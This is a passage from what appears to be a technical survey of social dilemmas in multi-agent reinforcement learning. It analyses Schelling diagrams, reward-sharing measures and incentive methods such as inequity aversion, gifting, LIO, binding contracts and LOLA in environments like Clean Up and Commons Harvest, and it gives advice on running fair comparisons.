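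*Statistical discrimination in learning agents* (2021) gives a simple example of reading the diagram. Each of six players either paddles or flails. When three of the other five paddle, a player earns about 800 by paddling and about 490 by flailing, so even a selfish player should paddle. In general, a game has fear if the curve for defecting is above the curve for cooperating at the left of the diagram, and greed if it is above at the right.

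### Fear and greed in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues drew diagrams for all nine SocialJax environments, averaging over 30 episodes. They trained the cooperators on a common reward and the defectors on individual rewards. They found fear in Coins, all three maps of Commons Harvest, Gift Refinements and Mushrooms. In these games an agent did better by defecting if some of the others defected, but by cooperating if all the others cooperated. They found greed in Clean Up, and it was also the main motive in Coop Mining and Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena.

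On the Open map of Commons Harvest, a single defector ruined the harvest for everyone else by taking the last apple in each patch. The cooperators had learned to leave plenty of apples, and they held back even more when a defector was around. On the Closed map, severe damage required more than one defector, because a lone defector that had stripped one room still had to find its way into the other. The minimum of three cleaners in Clean Up, mentioned earlier, also comes from these diagrams.

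Because of these thresholds, an incentive method can make more agents cooperate without raising the total return much. Getting six of the seven agents to cooperate on the Open map, or two agents to clean in Clean Up, may barely raise it. A study of Clean Up should therefore report how many agents clean as well as what they earn. Du and colleagues call the number of cooperators needed to make cooperation worthwhile the minimum viable coalition size, and note that a larger one generally takes more coordination.

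### The verdict depends on the policies

The result for Coins is suspicious because the diagram does not show greed. A player with a cooperative partner can collect everything a cooperator would and also take some of the partner's coins, so a skilled defector should earn more than a cooperator. The most likely explanation is that training failed to produce the best possible defectors. *Fairness over Equality* made cooperators for its unequal versions of Coins by barring them from taking the partner's coins, and defectors did earn more in those versions.

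Studies also disagree about whether Commons Harvest poses a real dilemma. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) built versions of Commons Harvest and Clean Up with hidden rules that change between episodes. To draw their diagrams, they used five copies of the language model GPT-6-Luna and told each copy to care either about the whole group or only about its own score.

| Study | Cooperators | Defectors | Commons Harvest | Clean Up |
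|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocialJax, Guo and colleagues | Trained on a common reward | Trained on individual rewards | Fear | Greed |
| Melting Pot, Willis and colleagues | Trained while sharing part of their reward | Trained on individual rewards | Fear and greed | A dilemma, motive not specified |
| OpenSocialJax, Guo and colleagues | Told to care about the group | Told to care only about their own score | Fear and greed | Greed |

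The rules differ somewhat between these versions, so the policies may not explain the whole disagreement. But policies with the same label can behave very differently. In the Melting Pot study, even the defectors in Clean Up usually cleaned the river, and the cooperators differed only in starting to clean at a lower level of pollution. Two cleaners were enough to reduce the pollution in that study, while SocialJax needed three. The finding of greed in Clean Up is more robust, since *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* also reports it.

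A diagram also leaves out any policy that nobody trained. In Commons Harvest, for example, an agent could eat more than its share but always leave the last apple in a patch. This agent might earn more than both the cooperators and the defectors who strip the patches, in which case the temptation to defect would be larger than the diagram shows.

Hughes and colleagues made the labels clearer by changing what agents could do, so readers know exactly what separates a cooperator from a defector. In Commons Harvest, they stopped the cooperators from picking apples in sparse areas. In Clean Up, they removed the defectors' ability to clean and gave the other agents a small group reward. A stricter test would train a new selfish agent against each fixed mix of cooperators and defectors and check whether it learns to cooperate.

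Another check needs no labels. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021) uses linear regression to test whether agents who cooperate more earn less themselves while groups that cooperate more earn more in total. This suits behaviour that varies by degree, but it covers only the range of behaviour that the agents happened to show, so the study also uses Schelling diagrams.

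### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

The gap between the two curves is measured in apples, coins or tokens, so it does not allow a comparison between games. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, proposed a measure that does not depend on the units. They imagine that all agents sign a contract to share their rewards. Each of the $n$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. Agent $i$ then receives

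$$r_i'=s\,r_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j.$$

Reward exchange moves reward between agents without changing the total. Every agent is fully selfish at $s=1$, while at $s=1/n$ everyone receives the same amount, as with a common reward.

The self-interest level, $s^*$, is the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while cooperating is at least as good as defecting for every agent, whatever the others do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, cooperating lowers a player's reward by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. If each player keeps a share $s$ of its reward and gives the rest to the other, a player loses $s$ by cooperating and gains $3(1-s)$ from its partner's reward. These are equal at $s=3/4$, and cooperating is better below that. For the versions of Chicken and Stag Hunt used earlier, the level is $2/3$.

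Now take five players who can each put 1 into a pot, which is tripled and split equally. A contribution of 1 returns 0.6 to each player, so the contributor loses 0.4 and the other four gain 0.6 each. With reward exchange, contributing changes the contributor's reward by

$$-0.4s+\frac{1-s}{4}\times(4\times0.6)=0.6-s.$$

A player therefore gains by contributing when the share kept is below 0.6. More generally, if there are $n$ players and the pot is multiplied by $k$, the self-interest level is $k/n$. With 30 players and a tripled pot, the level falls to 0.1.

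Cooperation can also be worthwhile only up to a point. Willis and colleagues (2025) describe a variant in which the first part of each contribution is multiplied by more than the rest. With multipliers of 4 and 2, and again with five players, agents who keep less than 0.8 of their reward will contribute the first part, but they will contribute everything only if they keep less than 0.4. Any single threshold for the game therefore depends on how much cooperation the researcher counts as full cooperation.

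Because $s^*$ can never be lower than $1/n$, it is hard to compare across games with different numbers of players. A level of 0.5 means that two players must share everything equally, but in a seven-player game it leaves each agent with six times as much of its own reward as it gets of any other agent's. It helps to convert the share into a ratio that compares how much an agent gains from another's reward with how much it gains from an equal reward of its own:

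$$\text{ratio}=\frac{1-s}{(n-1)\,s}.$$

The ratio is 0 for selfish agents and 1 for agents that share a common reward. In the five-player pot, cooperation becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 1/6.

Equal sharing is not always the most efficient contract. In one of the three-player games in the 2023 paper, each player's cooperation costs 1 and gives 3 to one particular neighbour. If the players share equally with everyone, they can keep at most 3/5 of their rewards, but they can keep up to 3/4 if each shares only with the player whose choice affects it. The measure based on equal sharing can therefore exaggerate the conflict in a game where agents affect only their neighbours.

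The selfishness level, a similarly named measure, has a weaker requirement. In *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024) add a multiple $\alpha$ of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff and look for the smallest $\alpha$ that makes the group's best outcome an equilibrium. When the sucker payoff $S$ is 0 and there is greed, this $\alpha$ is $(T-R)/(2R-T)$, which is 1/2 for the Prisoner's Dilemma above. For a Stag Hunt it is 0, because mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium. The selfishness level therefore does not reflect fear, while the self-interest level reflects both fear and greed.

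### Estimating the level by training

In a grid world, researchers have to find the self-interest level by experiment. Willis and colleagues did this for the Melting Pot versions of Commons Harvest, Clean Up and Externality Mushrooms. They first trained agents on their own rewards, starting with one agent and adding the others one at a time. They then continued training while lowering the share $s$ in stages, with five runs and 18 million steps at each stage. This test is demanding because agents have to give up selfish habits before they can cooperate.

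The estimate is the largest $s$ at which the group's return is not significantly worse than the best return at any $s$. In Commons Harvest, the seven agents collected 540 apples on average at $s=0.29$ but only 295 at $s=0.33$, so the estimate lies between those values. At $s=0.29$, an agent keeps 29% of its own reward and gets about 12% of each other agent's. In Clean Up, the estimate was between 0.25 and 0.29. In one recorded run, after the agents began exchanging rewards, one of them cleaned full-time, ate no apples and received only its share of the others' rewards.

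The Clean Up estimate depends on the choice of significance threshold. The average return was 4,613 at $s=0.25$ and 4,173 at $s=0.29$, and the difference had a p-value of 0.06. Willis and colleagues used a threshold of 0.1, so they ruled out $s=0.29$. With the more common threshold of 0.05, they would have accepted it, and the estimate would have matched the one for Commons Harvest. Using too few runs also makes the game look easier to resolve than it is, because noisy results make it harder to show that a return is worse.

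Agents that started out having learned the game alone, with no selfish habits towards others, also learned to cooperate at slightly higher values of $s$, though more slowly. The published levels are therefore cautious estimates of how much sharing a new group would need.

### Reward exchange in SocialJax

Guo and colleagues trained agents in all nine SocialJax environments at five ratios, from individual to common reward. The table gives the mean return at each ratio. Bold marks the smallest ratio at which agents reached at least 95% of the best return, and the last column converts that ratio into the share $s$ that each agent keeps.

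| Environment | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | **162** | 163 | 164 | 0.67 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | **420** | 0.14 |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | **323** | 338 | 0.18 |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | **328** | 342 | 0.18 |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,260 | **1,780** | 1,310 | 970 | 0.25 |
| Coop Mining | 446 | **727** | 741 | 729 | 726 | 0.44 |
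| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | **415** | 410 | 398 | 0.33 |
| Gift Refinements | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | **505** | 0.20 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 233 | **260** | 226 | 227 | 0.33 |

This result follows from the rules of Coins. Taking the partner's coin earns a player 1 and reduces the partner's total reward by 3, counting the lost chance to collect that coin. A player that values the partner's reward at more than a third of its own should therefore leave the coin. The agents took many of each other's coins when they valued the partner's reward at 0.25 times their own, and almost none at 0.5 times.

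Gift Refinements fits less well. A gift triples in value when it is given, so the threshold should again be about a third. Yet the return was only 299 at a ratio of 0.5 and 342 at 0.75, compared with 505 for a common reward. Guo and colleagues suggest that the incentive to free-ride is especially strong in this game. But at those ratios a gift already benefits the giver overall, apart from the time it takes, so the agents may instead have had trouble learning to give.

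The result for Harvest: Open is less certain than the bold figure suggests. A ratio of 0.75 gave a return of 393 apples (standard deviation 21), only six below the 95% cutoff, while the common reward gave 420 (standard deviation 35). Willis and colleagues needed much less sharing in their version of Commons Harvest, about 0.4 on the same scale. But their estimate for Clean Up, a share of 0.25, is equivalent to a ratio of 0.5, which agrees with SocialJax.

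### Why full sharing can do worse than partial sharing

In Clean Up, a common reward gave a lower return (970) than a ratio of 0.5 (1,780), even though a common reward leaves no conflict of interest. The standard deviation at 0.5 was large (340), but even a ratio of 0.25 did better than the common reward.

The probable reason is credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. With a common reward, an agent gets the same signal whether it eats an apple or stands still while another agent eats one. If the seven agents' rewards vary independently and by the same amount, an agent's own reward accounts for 14% of the variation in what it receives under a common reward, compared with 40% at a ratio of 0.5. A common reward can also produce lazy agents, which do little because they are rewarded for the others' work.

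Some sharing still helps agents learn to clean. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams*, analyse a small world with two places. Visiting one place makes a reward available at the other but gives a selfish agent no immediate reward. An agent that shares rewards with teammates gets part of the reward if one of them is collecting at that moment. A larger team makes this more likely but weakens the link between an agent's actions and its reward, so a medium amount of sharing can be best.

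Agents can earn less when they share all rewards than when they share most of them. In an earlier experiment, reported in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in Clean Up. When all rewards were shared, four agents typically cleaned while two picked about 700 apples each. The cleaners received so much from the pickers that they had little reason to try picking. When 20% of each agent's reward depended on its own apples and 80% on the group's average, two agents cleaned and four picked about 600 each. Mean return over all runs rose by 33%, from 230.3 to 305.5.

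That mixture is the same as reward exchange with a share of one third, or a ratio of 0.4, which is close to the best ratio in SocialJax. Neither study measured credit assignment directly, so that explanation remains a hypothesis, but the change in the division of labour supports it. In their repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperating is a single action and there is no work to divide, full sharing led to full cooperation.

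A common reward is therefore a poor upper limit for judging incentive methods. A method that beats it may only have given the agents a clearer learning signal. Even the best result across all levels of reward sharing can be far below what is achievable. In the Melting Pot version of Commons Harvest, seven agents together never collected as much as one trained agent did alone. Under a common reward, all seven would have gained if six had stayed out of the way and left the harvest to the seventh.

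### When a failure to learn looks like a dilemma

Selfish agents may do badly because cooperation does not benefit them individually, or because they never discovered that it does. Externality Mushrooms is an example of the second problem. Selfish agents that Willis and colleagues trained from scratch ate almost only the red mushrooms, which reward nobody else, and received little reward. Sharing rewards did not improve the group's return, even though the selfish agents' behavior looks like a typical social dilemma.

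Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow. An agent that eats green mushrooms, whose reward everyone shares, will therefore benefit later when others eat the new ones. This makes green the better choice even for a selfish agent. The agents trained from scratch missed this because the benefit comes many steps later, but agents that began alone, with the others added one at a time, did learn it. The Schelling diagram confirmed that the game was not a dilemma by the researchers' definition, since the group did best when one agent defected.

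SocialJax's version, Mushrooms, may have the same problem. Its selfish agents earned 232 and agents at a ratio of 0.5 earned 415, but nobody has shown that the selfish agents found the best selfish strategy. Guo and colleagues class the game as a form of Chicken, which has greed but no fear, but their diagram shows fear. The two versions have somewhat different regrowth rules, so the Melting Pot result does not establish whether Mushrooms has the problem.

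The return of 0 for selfish agents in SocialJax's Clean Up raises a similar doubt. If apples grow only when at least three agents clean, agents acting at random will rarely see cleaning produce apples. Willis and colleagues first taught a single agent to clean in an easier version, where any cleaning made some apples grow. After this training, three of the seven selfish agents in their recorded run cleaned the river at the start of the episode and again when the apples ran out. Part of the rise from 0 to 1,780 in SocialJax may therefore come from agents learning how to clean rather than from a change in their incentives.

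The evidence for a real dilemma is stronger in Commons Harvest. In groups of two to four, the Melting Pot agents kept the apple patches alive in all five runs. In groups of five to seven, the same agents began to overharvest and the patches collapsed. They had already learned to harvest sustainably, so a lack of skill does not explain the collapse.

Designers can run a similar test in other games by starting with agents that already cooperate and continuing to train each one on its own reward alone. If the agents go back to defecting and the group's return falls, the conflict is real. If they still cooperate after long training in which they also try defecting, the original failure to cooperate was probably a learning problem.

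## Comparing methods that change incentives

Once researchers have shown that selfish agents gain by defecting, they can compare ways to change that. Existing methods build social preferences into agents, let agents reward one another, let them sign binding contracts, or train them to anticipate how their partners will learn. Only some of these methods leave the agents selfish, and some published experiments give one method an advantage unrelated to incentives.

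### Inequity aversion

The guilt and envy penalties that Hughes and colleagues tested come from a model that economists use to explain how people behave in laboratory games about dividing money. In the version for learning agents, agent $i$ trains on the subjective reward

$$u_i^t=r_i^t-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\Big[\alpha\,\max(0,\;e_j^t-e_i^t)+\beta\,\max(0,\;e_i^t-e_j^t)\Big].$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the reward from the environment, $\alpha$ sets the strength of envy, and $\beta$ sets the strength of guilt. The quantity $e_j^t=\gamma\lambda e_j^{t-1}+r_j^t$ is a running total of agent $j$'s rewards in which older rewards count for less, at a rate set by $\gamma$ and $\lambda$. Agents seldom eat at the same moment, so without the running total, even agents who took strict turns would be penalized every time one of them ate an apple.

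Suppose one of five agents has a running total of 10 and the others have 5 each. With the values that gave the strongest results, $\alpha=5$ and $\beta=0.05$, the leader loses 0.25 at that step and each of the others loses 6.25.

In Clean Up, Hughes and colleagues compared groups of five such agents with groups that used the same learning algorithm without the penalties. The ordinary agents never found a good outcome for the group. When all five had the guilt penalty, two of them cleaned steadily and the group's return was much higher. The benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the penalty, which suggests that guilt works partly by immediately signaling harm that would otherwise show up much later. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier learning.

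Fines made envy effective in the common-pool game, but each fine took 1 from the sender's reward and 50 from the target's. One fine therefore cancelled the reward from 51 apples, and the group's total return improved far less than its harvest did.

Agents with guilt are also easy to exploit, because they keep cleaning while others eat. Guilt raised cooperation in Clean Up only when most of the group had it, so an owner who could choose would prefer to deploy the only agent without it.

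### Social value orientation

In psychology, social value orientation is a person's preference for how to divide resources with others. The range runs from competitive people, who want to come out ahead, to altruists, who want others to do well, as *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this preference into an angle. If agent $i$ receives $r_i$ and the others receive $\bar r_{-i}$ on average, the reward angle is

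$$\theta(R)=\arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

and the agent trains on

$$U_i=r_i-w\,\big|\theta^{\text{SVO}}-\theta(R)\big|.$$

The target $\theta^{\text{SVO}}$ is 0° for an individualist, 45° for an agent that prefers equal shares and 90° for an altruist. The weight $w$ sets how much the target matters. The angle depends only on how the agents divide the reward, so a 45° agent incurs no penalty in a group where everyone earns equally little. That may be why populations of 45° agents had a total return of only 1.1 in McKee and colleagues' version of Clean Up.

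Each trained population had 30 agents, who played in groups of five. In Clean Up, populations of individualists had a return of −9.9 and altruists 563.8, while mixed populations with an average angle of 75° did best, with 1,938.5. The altruists' rewards were also very unequal, scoring 0.41 on a scale where 1 means equal rewards, compared with 0.87 for the mixed populations. Most of the altruists worked for the others while a few collected the apples. In HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest, the altruists had a higher total return than the mixed populations (1,552.7 against 1,167.9) but a lower equality score (0.29 against 0.76), so which population did better depends on whether the measure includes how rewards are distributed.

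Guo and colleagues later varied the angle in all nine SocialJax environments. The table shows total returns for four of them, alongside those of selfish agents and agents trained on a common reward.

| Environment | Ordinary selfish | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | Common reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 50.58 | 1,060.25 | 1,410.53 | 970 |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 79.71 | 68.96 | 68.28 | 238.40 | 254.54 | 420 |
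| Mushrooms | 232 | 5.94 | 51.26 | 291.55 | 321.22 | 400.85 | 398 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena | 144 | 22.67 | 23.27 | 24.13 | 34.96 | 53.36 | 227 |

The rise in Clean Up from 0.02 to 1,410.53 shows that a group of altruists can keep the river clean and the apples growing. It doesn't show how to get selfish agents to do so, because the experimenters replaced the agents' goal but left the game unchanged. If six altruists are cleaning, the owner of the seventh agent still collects more apples by sending a selfish one.

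The 0° column is also a poor stand-in for selfish agents. A 0° agent incurs a penalty whenever the others earn anything, so it has a reason to keep their earnings low. In Mushrooms, agents at 0° earned 5.94 while ordinary selfish agents earned 232. Altruism therefore looks like a 67-fold improvement within the sweep, but it is a 1.7-fold improvement over ordinary selfish agents. In Prisoner's Dilemma: Arena, even the altruists earned less than ordinary selfish agents.

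At the other end of the scale, a 90° agent is penalised for its own earnings. Guo and colleagues observed that altruists in the Harvest games left apples for one another and sometimes harvested none. Both studies also chose the weight $w$ by testing altruistic agents and then used it for every other angle, which favours the altruists.

A recent alternative is to learn the built-in reward from examples. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, used two agents who share a tree with 16 apples. They recorded episodes and scored how well the pair withstood and recovered from disruptions, based on consumption, remaining apples, inequality and hunger. They then fitted a reward function $\hat R$ that gives higher totals to better-scoring episodes. In one version, whenever episode $\tau_a$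 scored higher than $\tau_b$, the fitting procedure minimised

$$\max\!\Big(0,\ \delta-\big[\hat R(\tau_a)-\hat R(\tau_b)\big]\Big),$$

where $\hat R(\tau)$ is the episode's total learned reward and $\delta$ is the required gap. Agents trained on a mixture of this reward and their own exhausted the apples less often. Anyone reusing the resilience score should check its formula, which multiplies a sum over time by the length of that time and so counts duration twice. As with a social value orientation, the experimenters decide what the agents care about.

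### Gifts

Gifting leaves the agents' goals alone and adds an action, which is to hand over some of one's own reward. In the version that Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, studied, an agent that gives $g_i$ has its payoff changed by

$$\sigma_i=-g_i+\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}g_j.$$

Gifting transfers reward between agents without changing the total. In a one-shot game, an agent always does better by giving nothing, whatever the others do, so Wang and colleagues could prove that gifting adds no new pure-strategy equilibria. Gifting therefore does not solve the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and it can help only where cooperation is already an equilibrium that learners tend to miss, as in a Stag Hunt.

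In Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunt, agents receive 2 each for hunting together and 1 for foraging, and an agent that hunts alone takes a loss. They trained 1,024 pairs of agents in each condition, with gifts of 10. The second column, derived from the payoffs, shows how likely the partner must be to hunt for hunting to be the better choice.

| Payoff for hunting alone | Chance needed that partner hunts | Pairs that learned to hunt, without gifts | With gifts |
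|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 75% | 25.4% | 22.0% |
| −6 | 87.5% | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| −10 | 91.7% | 0.0% | 19.0% |

Gifts helped when hunting alone was dangerous, though about four pairs in five still ended up foraging. Wang and colleagues attribute the improvement to gifts reducing the recipient's risk. But both players act at once, so the gift arrives whether the recipient hunts or forages, and it can't change which action gives the recipient more reward. The improvement must come from how gifts affect learning. In repeated games, a gift can depend on what the partner did before, which allows new equilibria. In a ten-round version, the success rate rose from 0.0% to 19.7%.

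### Learned incentives

An agent that gives a reward benefits only after the recipient has learned from it, often many episodes later. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with what follows in the same episode, so agents rarely learn to give well. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, get round this with a method called LIO. Each agent has its usual policy and a separate incentive function, a neural network that looks at what the others do and decides how much to reward each of them. Training repeats four steps:

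1. The agents play an episode, and each receives its environment reward plus whatever the others give it.
2. Each agent updates its policy to earn more of this combined reward.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function according to how the recipients' new behaviour affected its own environment reward.

If $\eta_i$ stands for the settings of agent $i$'s incentive function, step 4 maximises

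$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\hat r_i^{\,t}\Big]-\alpha\sum_t\gamma^t\sum_{j\neq i} g_{ij}^t(\eta_i),$$

where $\hat r_i^{\,t}$ is the agent's environment reward in the second episode, $g_{ij}^t$ is what it gave agent $j$ in the first, and $\alpha$ now weights the cost of giving. The calculation traces the effect of $\eta_i$ through each recipient's policy update to the giver's later reward.

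The main test was Escape Room. In the two-player version, one agent must pull a lever, losing 1 reward, before the other can leave through a door and receive 10. The best joint return is 9. A selfish agent won't pull the lever unprompted, but if the other agent transfers it between 1 and 10 reward for doing so, both end up better off than if they stay put. Over 20 runs, pairs of LIO agents came close to 9, and groups of three, which need two lever-pullers, came close to their maximum of 8. Ordinary selfish learners ended with negative returns. Agents with a plain "give reward" action succeeded in some runs and failed in others. In a small two-agent Clean Up, one LIO agent cleaned while the other ate apples and gave it reward, and the pair earned more than inequity-averse agents.

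LIO does not deduct the rewards an agent gives from that agent's own environment reward. They count as a penalty only when the giver updates its incentive function, so the recipient's extra reward is not taken from any other agent. By contrast, *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reports that gifts in Lupu and Precup's original gifting experiments worked best when they were deducted from the giver's own reward.

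Recipients also have no way to refuse. Yang and colleagues paired one LIO agent with an ordinary learner in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The LIO agent rewarded its partner for cooperating and then defected. Their joint reward was about −3, compared with −2 when two LIO agents cooperated. Chelărescu warns that agents able to change each other's rewards can lead others into policies that are against their interests, and notes that most experiments use similar agents, which makes this problem less likely to appear.

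### Binding contracts

A contract fixes the payments between agents before play begins. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), one agent proposes a rule that transfers reward between agents depending on the state and their actions, and that may include a payment on signing. If all agents accept the rule, they play with the transfers in force. Otherwise, they play the original game. The transfers always sum to zero.

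In the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, a contract could require a defector to pay the other player 1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 1.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 whatever the partner does. Both players gain by signing, because each can expect 3 with the contract and 1 without it.

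Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They show that every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximizes total reward if the agents observe the full state, only one of them can propose a contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat it wouldn't carry out.

The proposer can take all the gain from a contract. In the example, the partner gets 1 without a contract, so it has no reason to reject one that leaves it with 1. The proposer can therefore add a signing fee of 2 to the fine, which gives the proposer 5 and its partner 1. Because the proposer keeps everything above its partner's fallback, it does best when the total is as large as possible. The guarantee fails if several agents can propose, since an agent may then gain by improving its own fallback before another agent makes an offer. Limiting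 the transfers to make the outcome fairer may also reduce the total.

Christoffersen and colleagues compared contracts against gifting, selfish training and a central controller that chose every agent's actions. They tested groups of two, four and eight agents in a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each of $n$ agents earns $n$ if all cooperate and 1 if all defect. With contracts, the groups reached the best possible totals of 4, 16 and 64, compared with 2, 4 and 8 for mutual defection.

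In Clean Up, a contract gave an agent up to 0.2 in reward for each piece of waste it cleaned, taken jointly from the other agents' rewards. Ordinary training worked poorly with larger groups, because an agent can't tell whether a contract is good until the others have learned to respond to it. The researchers' training method, MOCA, first trains agents to play under random contracts, then fixes how they play while they learn which contracts to propose and accept. Over five runs, MOCA matched or beat the central controller in Clean Up. The controller is a weak standard for the best achievable result, though, because the number of joint actions it has to search grows exponentially with the number of agents.

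The experimenters also chose what the contracts could reward. In Harvest, the contract took reward from agents that ate apples with fewer than four other apples nearby, so the experimenters had already identified the harmful act. Agents that could only give gifts had to learn which act was harmful. The scheme gives every agent a veto, but MOCA's second phase used the responses of only two sampled agents to judge each proposal. With eight agents, this left out five of the seven who had not made the proposal.

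Contracts also raised cooperation among the language models in Tewolde's comparison.

### Anticipating how a partner learns

In opponent shaping, an agent takes into account that its behaviour now will affect what its partner learns. LIO does this with payments. An earlier method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), does it through the agent's ordinary actions. Let $\theta_i$ and $\theta_j$ be the parameters of two agents' policies and $J_i$ and $J_j$ their expected returns. A standard learner adjusts $\theta_i$ to increase $J_i(\theta_i,\theta_j)$ and treats its partner as fixed. A LOLA agent tries to increase

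$$J_i(\theta_i,\ \theta_j+\Delta\theta_j),\qquad \Delta\theta_j=\beta\,\nabla_{\theta_j}J_j(\theta_i,\theta_j),$$

where $\Delta\theta_j$ is the partner's next learning step and $\beta$ is its learning rate. That step depends on $\theta_i$, so the agent can change its own behaviour to influence it. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for instance, an agent that cooperates only after its partner has cooperated makes cooperation the more rewarding thing for the partner to learn.

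In that game, LOLA agents reached about the same result as LIO agents, a joint reward near −2, which corresponds to mutual cooperation. In Escape Room, Yang and colleagues let LOLA agents give each other rewards, but the agents solved the game in only some of the 20 runs. One likely reason is that LOLA relies on a prediction of the partner's next learning step, while LIO measures the step's effect after it happens.

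LOLA needs no transfers or enforcement, but it needs the partner's learning rule and parameters, or good estimates of them. The partner must also still be learning, which rules out Melting Pot's pre-trained background players. A selfish shaper does not always aim for mutual cooperation, because it gets more reward if it can teach its partner to cooperate while it defects.

*Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) instead gives the foresight to a central planner. This avoids having agents compete to shape one another, but it requires everyone to accept the planner.

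### What each method assumes

| Method | What agents must know | Who changes rewards | Who enforces | Who pays | Can an agent refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's recent rewards | The experimenter, before training | Nobody for guilt; envious agents may fine others | No transfers; a fine costs both sides | No |
| Social value orientation | The others' average reward | The experimenter, before training | Nobody | No transfers | No |
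| Gifting | Only their own reward | Any agent, by giving | The environment delivers the gift | The giver | A giver can; a recipient can't |
| Learned incentives (LIO) | Others' actions, and how they learn | Any agent, through its incentive function | The environment delivers the payment | Nobody in the environment; giving counts as a cost only in training | A recipient can't |
| Binding contracts | The state and actions that trigger payments | All agents, by signing | The environment, perfectly and for free | Whoever the contract names | Yes, before play but not after |
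| Opponent shaping (LOLA) | The partner's policy and learning rule | Nobody | Nobody | No transfers | No, though a partner can stop learning |

The last column matters most to a designer whose agents will belong to different owners. The designer can't count on rival firms to build a guilt penalty into their agents, but the firms might sign a contract. Contracts have the strongest theoretical support for selfish agents, but they assume an enforcer that sees every relevant act, never makes a mistake and costs nothing. Researchers could weaken this assumption by having the environment miss some violations or charge the group for monitoring.

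### Setting up a fair comparison

A study needs to retrain agents under every method with the same algorithm and network, and to include ordinary selfish agents as a baseline. It also helps to run selfish agents that have a method's extra observations and actions but with every transfer set to zero. If these agents also improve on the baseline, the extra information helped and the incentive may not have. If a contract identifies the harmful act for its agents, the gifting agents should have that information too.

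The incentive's cost belongs in the result. A study should record each agent's environment reward, what it received and what it paid:

$$R_i^{\text{net}}=R_i^{\text{env}}+\text{received}_i-\text{paid}_i.$$

Transfers between agents should cancel in the group's total, while payments from outside, fines that destroy reward and the cost of monitoring should all reduce it. In Escape Room, for example, a payment of 2 from the agent at the door to the lever-puller leaves them with 8 and 1, for a total of 9. If nobody deducts the payment from the agent at the door, the total appears to be 11.

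To test whether agents would keep using a method if they could opt out, the experimenter can draw a Schelling diagram in which "uses the method" replaces "cooperates". With seven agents, there are eight mixes, from no agents using the method to all seven, so five runs of each take 40 training runs. The vertical axis should show net reward rather than subjective reward, which includes whatever preference the experimenter gave the agent. If agents without the method always earn more, self-interested owners of agents would abandon it.

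Experimenters have to decide what happens when an agent refuses a contract. Under the unanimity rule, a single refusal cancels the contract for everyone. If the contract binds only those who sign, an agent in Clean Up can refuse and still eat the apples that grow because the signatories clean the river, which brings back the free-rider problem. Both rules are worth testing.

Matching the training budget means counting every step in the environment, including both episodes that LIO plays for each update and the random contracts that take up much of MOCA's training. Each method should also get the same number of trial settings for tuning. A sweep of social value orientation should choose $w$ separately for each angle. The selfish baseline needs the same total number of training steps, since longer training may change what it learns.

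Studies in this field commonly use five runs per method, but five can easily miss an effect when each run either succeeds or fails. In Wang and colleagues' medium-risk Stag Hunt, gifts raised the success rate from 8.6% to 21.4%. With five runs of each, the chance of seeing no successes would be 64% without gifts and 30% with them. A study should show the result of every run, and use dozens of runs when the game takes little enough compute.

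Common reward is useful as a reference point, but it doesn't belong in the ranking, because its agents have no conflict of interest to overcome. One way to use it is to report the share of the gap between selfish agents and common reward that a method closes:

$$\frac{R_{\text{method}}-R_{\text{selfish}}}{R_{\text{common}}-R_{\text{selfish}}}.$$

For SocialJax's altruists, this share is 0.53 in Harvest: Open and 1.45 in Clean Up. A value above 1 means common reward fell short of what the group could achieve, so the raw returns should be reported with the share.

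## Testing with unfamiliar partners and scoring the result

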